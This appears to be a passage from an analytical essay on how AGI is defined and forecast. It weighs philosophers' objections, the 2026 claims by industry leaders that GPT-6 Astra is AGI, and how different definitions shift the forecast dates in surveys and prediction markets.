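For the lowest tier, they could cite a March 2025 study by other researchers at San Diego, in which judges in a Turing test picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Several philosophers replied in signed comments below the Daily Nous post. Blog comments are quick, unreviewed reactions, but some of these address the core of the argument.

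Tim Maudlin objected in his comment that a big enough look-up table could pass any test of typed questions and answers. The table would list every way a conversation could have gone so far, with a suitable reply to each. A machine that only found the right row and printed the reply would not be intelligent, though the people who filled in the table might be. If so, intelligence cannot be the same thing as doing the tasks.

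Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>470</sup>, strings of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly follow at each point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> sensible strings, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible in practice but says this is irrelevant. He is right about the definition, since one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. The table's size matters more to the inference, because a machine that fits in a building can't be answering new questions by having stored every possible answer.

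Maudlin also denies that it is biased to require more evidence of intelligence from machines than from people. In a grocery store, he can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If he learned that many people had been trying hard to make convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. He argues that knowing a speaker is human is relevant in the same way, because we attribute intelligence to others when we think they are doing something suitably similar to what we do.

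Suppose, for illustration, that a good conversation is ten times as likely to come from something intelligent as from something unintelligent. If we were already 99% sure that a human stranger was intelligent, the conversation would make us 99.9% sure. If we thought a machine had only a 5% chance of being intelligent, the same conversation would raise that to about 34%. But if the machine was trained to sound like people, the conversation might be only twice as likely to come from an intelligent machine, which would raise 5% to about 10%. The same behaviour can therefore justify different conclusions without any bias. Further evidence would still raise the figure, particularly evidence that imitation explains poorly, such as a solution to a previously unsolved problem.

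Another commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him, and he said no, citing the look-up table again. He wants some reason to think that the process behind the answers resembles ours, which research on how models work might one day provide. He would more readily trust the behaviour of a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so he does not object to silicon itself.

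Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use experiments to make the same point in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few people conclude from this that pigeons reason as humans do. A more recent experiment asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating, even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty.

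The second experiment is more damaging to Chen and colleagues' argument because it found a difference in behaviour. An observer can detect misplaced confidence from behaviour alone, so it counts against the models by the standard that Chen and colleagues propose. It is less clear how heavily it counts, since people are often overconfident too.

### Agency, bodies and learning

Chen and colleagues answer a series of objections, usually by arguing that intelligence does not require the feature current AI systems lack, even though humans have it.

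They concede that language models don't form goals of their own. Even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. But in their view, autonomy matters to moral responsibility and not to intelligence. They compare such models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately whenever someone asks and otherwise does nothing.

Will Conner, in another signed comment, considers this argument much too hasty. He describes a plausible view that general intelligence requires a system to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. On that view, the oracle is merely a source of answers, and calling it intelligent assumes what Chen and colleagues need to prove. Conner adds that if the view is right, language models could not be generally intelligent even in principle. He doesn't claim to know that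 the view is right, and it would rule out only one kind of system, not AGI in general. The oracle is also harder to count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which explicitly requires autonomy.

Chen and colleagues reject the view that intelligence requires a body, which they attribute to an "anthropocentric bias". They write that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not diminish when he could no longer move or speak unaided.

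Daniel Story, also in a signed comment, was puzzled by that charge. The article defines general intelligence by the tasks a human can do, so its own standard is anthropocentric. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so an alien without one might be highly intelligent and still not meet the definition. Story therefore thinks the article's meaning of "intelligence" shifts from doing what humans do to something a very different creature could have.

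This seems to be a real flaw, though Chen and colleagues could repair it. They could say that moving a body is not a cognitive task, as Morris and colleagues in effect did when they left physical tasks out of their levels, or they could rely on the word "almost". Either repair would make the definition easier for a language model to meet, so they would need some other reason for making it. Conner also objects that the alien may be an example of intelligence but not of general intelligence, which is the article's subject and may require more. He thinks Hawking is a poor comparison for a mind without a body, since Hawking had a body and acted on his own goals. Some people think a body is necessary because a mind needs to act on its surroundings and adapt to what happens, which is not the reason the article attacks.

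Children learn words from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two are equal at chess, but the faster learner would probably do better if both had to take up a new game. Whether slow learning matters therefore depends on whether general intelligence is a set of abilities or the ability to acquire more of them. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and under that definition the chess example doesn't answer the objection.

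Elisa Freschi argues in her comment that the difference in data points to a difference in kind. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern while the model depends on the quantity of data. Chen and colleagues answer the objection about hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently, by observing that people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. Freschi replies that models make a completely different type of mistake from people. That would matter to an employer, who can roughly predict where a tired accountant will make mistakes but may be unable to do so for a model.

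### Which part of the case the critics reject

Some critics question what the evidence shows rather than the evidence itself. In a signed comment, Kenny Easwaran questions the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call it coherent to hold that nobody has it, but set this view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They think Turing would have agreed with them that humans have general intelligence, which Easwaran doubts. Turing showed that a universal computing machine can do whatever any other such machine can do, once it has a description of the other machine, but it is not clear that he thought human intelligence was universal in any comparable way. If general intelligence is a myth, neither AGI nor human general intelligence exists.

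The blog post *Turing cycles*, discussed earlier, criticizes the *Nature* article for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the second just meant the first in a machine. If "AGI" names something well beyond ordinary AI, a chatbot could be artificial and generally intelligent and still not be AGI.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject both the definition and the evidence. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They also say that some writers have since weakened this meaning by equating AGI with success on benchmarks, and others by defining it in economic terms. But early definitions don't fully fit this account. Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military work, and the 2007 paper by Legg and Hutter, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, set no threshold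 for a machine to pass.

Their case against the evidence is stronger. A model trained on material that closely resembles a test may do well on the test but badly on slightly different problems. They cite medical studies in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models weren't using it. Minor changes also made the models unstable. They also mention an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure is a forecast about the economy, though, and slow or clumsy adoption of very able systems could also produce it. The reply also predates GPT-6 Astra, so the failings it lists, including trouble with long tasks and a need for human help to set up and correct the work, are those of earlier models.

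| Critic | Where the reply appeared | What it rejects | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maudlin | Signed blog comment | Definition by behaviour; also discounts behaviour as evidence about machines | Evidence that a system works in a way suitably like ours |
| Story | Signed blog comment | Definition, which shifts within the article | One definition used throughout |
| Conner | Signed blog comment | Definition, for dismissing agency and adaptive feedback too quickly | A fuller argument, or a system that forms and pursues its own goals |
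| Freschi | Signed blog comment | Evidence, because models learn and err differently | A system that learns from little data |
| Easwaran | Signed blog comment | The assumption that humans have general intelligence | A defence of that assumption |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | *Nature*, with a longer version in Marcus's newsletter | Definition and evidence | Reliable performance on unfamiliar problems outside benchmarks |

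### Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's definition

A similar argument arose around the turn of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reports that the policy writer Dean Ball had called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

Cotra disagreed on the evidence. She wrote that people could do some useful cognitive jobs that Opus 4.5 could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. One such job doesn't show that the model fails the charter's definition, which requires only "most" work, not all. Her more general explanation supports her view better. She thought AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly, so they often failed at long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at tasks they could do in one go. These weaknesses would affect a great many jobs.

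However, she did not think the point was worth arguing about much. She called the systems "pretty general and pretty intelligent" and said the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". She proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To reach this milestone, the systems would have to repair their own buildings, mine quartz, make chips from it and find new sources of energy when the old ones ran out.

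The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run a power grid but people still did the work, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra counts this as an advantage, because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate themselves quickly once they can. She also admits there may be a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining humans are replaceable.

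She thought such a population would probably exist within ten years, and suspected that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast crazy. If she is right about them, their main disagreement with her is not about Opus 4.5 but about the next decade of AI, for which they have very different expectations. Arguing about whether to call a model AGI had hidden that disagreement.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

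OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, notes that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The company's launch materials, however, made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

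Brockman also imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. In the version printed in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, he thought the answer would be "about this time", and perhaps this model. On this account, the ability already exists, but people will only later judge it to be AGI.

Something can exist before people recognize it. In December 2008, the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007. The economy had been in recession for a year, whatever people called it at the time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a similar point when they compare current AI models to ENIAC, which was later recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

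The comparison works less well if the standard changes in the meantime. Brockman was predicting what people will say, and they might date AGI to 2026 because the word had come to mean roughly what Astra could do. They might equally pick GPT-4, or a much better model from 2028. To claim that Astra itself is AGI, he would have had to name a standard. It is doubtful that Astra meets the charter's standard. It does more on its own than earlier OpenAI models, but Business Standard reports that it scored 41.4% on a benchmark of automating multi-step office workflows.

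### Huang's two definitions, and none

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had said so before, in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). Fridman proposed defining AGI as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Asked how far off it was, Huang said, "I think it's now."

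Huang then made the standard easier to meet by pointing out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but had not said "forever". He said an AI agent might create an app that became an instant success and faded after a couple of months, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On this reading, AGI is a system that could succeed briefly in business through luck, which requires neither reliability nor much breadth. Huang was also describing what a system could do, since he named no company that an AI had built to that value. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune in September that until somebody sees one, "it's a hypothetical".

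TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang told investors in August that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. A system that is general only for certain tasks is hard to distinguish from a narrow one. His September post gave no definition of AGI, and Roytburg (2026) observes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that it didn't mention the billion-dollar company.

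### The answers of Marcus and Walsh

*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the launch, had already given Astra some credit, calling it impressive and probably a genuine advance. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra built them when it solved the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The key question for him was how robust that ability is. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

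He was harsher on Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

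Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived at a barely competent level, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It notes that he helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which refers to a well-educated adult, and then switched to a list with several items that look more like superintelligence. The charge is partly fair. According to Roytburg, the tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Most educated adults can do the first, but very few could do the last. Marcus and Brundage require eight successes out of ten, so if three or more of the tasks are as hard as the screenplay, hardly anyone would pass. But they drew up the list well before Astra existed, so Marcus was not reacting to Astra having met a lower standard.

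Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He said he would eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This resembles Chollet's criterion, under which AI falls short of AGI as long as some tasks are easy for people but not for AI. But Walsh was making a prediction and named no such task.

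Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, gave the same magazine a different reason for doubting Brockman. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI "because there is no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but it is an equally good reason not to assert that AGI is still to come.

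### What the argument takes for granted

Walsh, Cotra and Marcus all treat it as possible that an existing system could turn out to be AGI. Walsh bet his hat that he could find a task that Astra fails, Cotra looked for jobs that Opus 4.5 could not do, and Marcus checked Astra against ten criteria and granted that it met one or two. If they had thought that no existing system could be AGI by definition, they would have had no reason to check, just as nobody investigates whether a particular bachelor is married.

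Not everyone in the dispute makes this assumption. Rebecca Johnson and *Turing cycles* criticize the question, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though Information Age reports that he also thought it was "sort of" here. None of them says that the term can apply only to future systems. This is only modest evidence about how people use the word, because someone who thinks AGI is future by definition might see no point in discussing Astra's abilities, and so be missing from debates like these.

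### Who gains from each verdict

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes Huang's financial interests. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold the chips that trained Astra, and Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 were about to come into use. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there and was raising about $3 billion at the time.

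OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suggested that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. It no longer had a contractual reason to claim that it had, because its payments to Microsoft had stopped depending on AGI in April. The claim may also harm a company if governments take it seriously. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

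Sceptics also have interests in this debate, although less money is at stake. Marcus has paying subscribers and a long public record of doubting language models. Forrester advises businesses on technology, and clients who believe that AGI is here but barely competent have a reason to want advice.

Investors' judgement might be more useful, because they lose money if they are wrong. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a good guide, and that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better one. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year,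 real rates would be near 10%, but they are far below that, and Astra hardly changed them. However, real rates reflect what investors expect to happen to the economy, so they could stay where they are even if Astra matched a well-educated adult at every task, provided investors expected businesses to be slow to use it.

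## How the definition moves forecast dates

One forecaster may expect AGI in 2028 and another in 2050 because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or because they use "AGI" for different points on the same path. In the second case, the definition alone accounts for the 22-year difference.

### Strict definitions and joint conditions

Suppose one definition requires a system to match typical adults at most cognitive tasks, and another requires it to match the best experts at all of them. Any system that meets the second also meets the first. If W is the weaker definition, S the stricter one and t any year, then:

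P(S by t) ≤ P(W by t)

If every system that meets definition S also meets definition W, someone who gives W a 40% chance of being met by 2035 can't consistently give S a 45% chance, and their median date for S can't be earlier than their median for W. This rule doesn't apply when a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A system might earn enormous profits without having any lasting memory, so OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit condition could be met before or after a system scores 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks.

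Many definitions require a system to meet several conditions, so the forecast date for AGI is when the last one is expected to be met. If AI can learn on the job by 2031 but can't assemble furniture until 2040, AGI arrives in 2040 under a definition that requires both, and faster progress in learning on the job would not make that date earlier.

Suppose a definition sets three conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met by 2030. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If all three depend on the same breakthrough and would be met together, the chance is 50%. That is the maximum, because meeting all three can't be more likely than meeting any one of them. For AI, the chance is probably between these two figures. The same chips and training methods improve many abilities at once, but a robot also needs good hands, which more computing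 power doesn't supply.

Other definitions require only one of several conditions, as Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI did. With the same three independent conditions, the chance of meeting at least one by 2030 is 1 − 0.125, or 87.5%. Changing "all" to "any" therefore raises the forecast from 12.5% to 87.5%, even though the estimate for each condition stays the same.

If a system already meets the definition of AGI, there is no arrival date to forecast. People who count Morris and colleagues' "emerging" level as AGI, for example, would place its arrival in the past.

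### One forecast, several dates

In an invented example, Ana and Ben agree completely about the future of AI. Both think that in 2026 it can do 60% of office tasks as well as a typical office worker, and that the share it can't do will halve every four years. That share is 40% in 2026, 20% in 2030, 10% in 2034, and 40% × (1/2)<sup>(t − 2026)/4</sup> in year t.

| Share of tasks that AGI must be able to do | Date of AGI |
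|---|---|
| 50% | 2024, already past |
| 80% | 2030 |
| 90% | 2034 |
| 99% | 2047 |
| 100% | Never |

If Ana's definition requires 80% and Ben's requires 99%, they give dates 17 years apart. They make the same predictions about what AI will do in any given year, so Ana's earlier date doesn't make her more optimistic.

The size of the difference depends on the forecast they share. If they instead expected steady progress of 5 percentage points a year, their forecast dates would be 2030 for 80% and late 2033 for 99%, less than four years apart. Requiring the last few per cent of tasks delays the forecast date for AGI most when those tasks are the hardest to automate. People who expect AI to speed up its own development have less reason to argue about definitions, because they expect it to pass all the thresholds within a short time.

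### High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour

The best-known difference of this kind comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which included two questions that look almost the same. The HLMI question asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the question about full automation of labour (FAOL) asked the same about every occupation. For both questions, the researchers were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

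Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. The two earlier surveys in the series, the first published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), showed a similar gap.

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
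|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job involves deciding what to do next as well as doing each separate task, but that decision is also a task, and it is hard to see why automating it should take another 69 years.

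Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They say that if the two terms name the same event, it would seem to be a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes people's answers. They also note that only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, researchers had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last that AI could do. Some may have thought about physical work only when asked about occupations, or imagined companies actually replacing their staff despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

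The survey can't show how many of the 69 years each of these explanations accounts for. Most of the gap probably comes from framing, in a broad sense, because the written definitions differ so little. The main real difference between them is the assumption about disruption, which could explain the gap only if researchers expected a very long interruption to science.

That doesn't make 2047 the better estimate. When all the conditions have to hold, the last one to be met determines the date, so thinking about the last job to be automated is a sensible way to forecast full automation. People who answered the HLMI question may have pictured typical tasks and forgotten the ones that are hard to automate. But respondents may also have been wrong about which jobs would be last. They most often named computing and mathematics, and AI has since become very good at programming.

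The form of the question can also change the forecasts of similar people using the same definition. Half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave dates for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight in both the HLMI and FAOL results, so this effect doesn't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

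The label "HLMI" has also had several meanings. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave most respondents a looser definition of "human-level machine intelligence". It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. An older survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, referred to "most human professions" and "a typical human". Sarma and colleagues use Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI when they discuss the 69-year gap, although the 2023 survey's definition covered every task. They also describe FAOL as requiring deployment, although the survey's instructions ruled out that requirement. Since careful reviewers can confuse these definitions, respondents probably can too.

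In September 2026, AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, published a newer survey with a 50% date of 2042 for HLMI. The researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the models discussed above existed, so the survey was already partly out of date when it came out.

Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed old predictions and found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked. If forecasters always did this, AGI would always seem to be in the future, even if its definition stayed the same. But the analysis used a small set of predictions, and the distance shrank in the surveys, where the 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and about 17 in December 2024.

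### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

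- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise when professionals get better with the help of AI. But the definition is demanding, because a system that falls short in a single occupation is enough to postpone AGI.

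The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

People often quote the year 2050 without the condition that the panel ever agrees. If there is an 80% chance that it ever agrees, and a 50% chance that any such agreement comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. If the overall chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people. The forecast is also for the panel's agreement, which could come years after a qualifying system exists.

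A footnote in the same post gives a higher standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The longer definition appears with the results, so the panel presumably used it, but a reader who saw only the footnote would have a different idea of what the experts expect in 2050.

The institute's 2050 and the AI Impacts surveys' 2042 or 2047 rest on different definitions, neither of which is simply stricter, so the later date doesn't show that the institute's experts are more cautious. The surveys' definition, HLMI, includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much, but it compares them with some of the best professionals and requires a product that people can buy.

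The panel also forecast a much narrower milestone, using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. The median expert thought that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks. The panel's dates for the two milestones were therefore 20 years apart. Anyone who treated eight-hour software tasks as a sign of AGI could cite these experts in support of 2030.

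### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound |
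| Knowledge or language | Working out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences | High marks on exam questions in a wide range of subjects |
| Technical skill | A good score in mathematics on the SAT, a US university entrance exam | Solving programming problems of the sort set in job interviews |
| Further condition | Exploring the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions |

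In July 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. The model car requirement probably explains a large part of the four-year difference, because language models have improved much faster than robots.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition with the robotics condition is both too strict and not strict enough. An AI that could do office jobs remotely or help with scientific research might fail because of the robotics. But a system could pass without being able to work on a long project by itself or have a new scientific idea, so it might be of little use in most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues think that websites like Metaculus tend to give earlier dates than surveys because the websites need checkable conditions, which make the target narrower and easier to reach. That seems right for exams and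 programming problems, but the model car condition may make the date later.

Forecasters on both questions predict when somebody will have devised, tested and publicly announced such a system. A model might already have all four abilities on the weaker list while the question stays open because nobody has tested one system on all four. Developers have little commercial reason to test their newest model on a 1984 video game, so the forecasts are partly about whether anyone will run the tests.

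Forecasters can also disagree while using the same definition. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus community's forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. 80,000 Hours suspects that people who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus are unusually keen on the subject, which might make their dates earlier.

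### Shane Legg's "minimal AGI"

Legg, who suggested the term AGI for the 2007 book, forecast for years that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that he stood by this forecast at a conference that year. At the time, he used "AGI" to mean a machine with roughly the mental abilities of people, and perhaps some extra ones.

Legg has since distinguished two kinds of AGI. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" as one that can do everything human minds can, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Someone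 who reserves "AGI" for the full version could therefore accept Legg's forecast and still call 2028 much too early.

In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus accuses Legg of moving the goalposts. Legg had written on social media that by AGI he meant doing better than typical people at virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus says this is subtly different from what the two had discussed in public the year before, and much easier to achieve. If he is right, Legg became less optimistic even though he kept his forecast at 50% by 2028, because a looser definition should have a higher probability of being met by the same date.

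In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* reported that Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He considered it premature to say that AGI already existed, despite claims from Nvidia and OpenAI. At the end of November, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate to 65%, after a month in which researchers using AI announced a series of results in mathematics and physics, many of which still needed independent checks.

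The Russian report doesn't quote Legg, and it refers to AGI without the word "minimal". Its wording could also mean either before 2028 begins or before it ends, and in late November 2026 those deadlines were 13 and 25 months away. If the definition and deadline are the same as in September, the whole increase reflects a change in what Legg expects of AI.

Demis Hassabis gives a similar date for what may be a harder target. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), he defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. If passing the test required a new theory of the kind Einstein produced, Hassabis's AGI would be close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expects later. The two colleagues would then disagree by several years about when to expect the same achievement,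 although their AGI dates look almost identical.

### Milestones without the word AGI

Some forecasters avoid the problem by choosing narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of superintelligence and of an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates programming.

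The group has made the first of these more exact. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The company doesn't have to fire anybody, so the milestone doesn't depend on employment law or managers' loyalty to their staff. But somebody still has to judge which the company would choose, and no company is likely to test this in practice.

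A fixed milestone makes it easier to tell when forecasters have changed their minds. When the group replaced its model in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of programming moved three to five years later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Its August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. Neither change was due to the definition of AGI.

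*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), by contrast, considers whether anyone will be able to score a forecast that leaves AGI undefined. The forecast, "AGI 2027", is the last of nine predictions for the next twelve months in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich scores his predictions every year, and judges a prediction with several conditions by all of them. He counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions. It was already true when he made it by some of the looser standards discussed above, though it would be a very bold claim by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard.

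Reports of narrow milestones can still cause confusion. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid improvement driven by AI's own research. A reader could easily take 2027 as a date for AGI, but such a period might begin with systems that are excellent at AI research and mediocre at much else.

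In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people discussing these dates are often talking about different things. He separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task. His own disagreement with the AI Futures Project, however, is about the same milestone. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50%, which is lower than the project's estimate.

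### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters may have in mind. In the first, an AI system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, it is part of products or working practices that many people use. In the third, its effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states are large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

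Legg made both kinds of forecast on the same occasion in 2024. He thought AGI might come soon but that practical deployment was "decades away", because AI had to become cheaper and robotics had to mature. Quoting only one half of this could make him sound either very excited about AI or rather sceptical of it.

The delay between the stages can be long. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI. Software spreads much faster than new factory machinery, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable system could also help with its own deployment, for instance by rewriting a company's old software to work with it.

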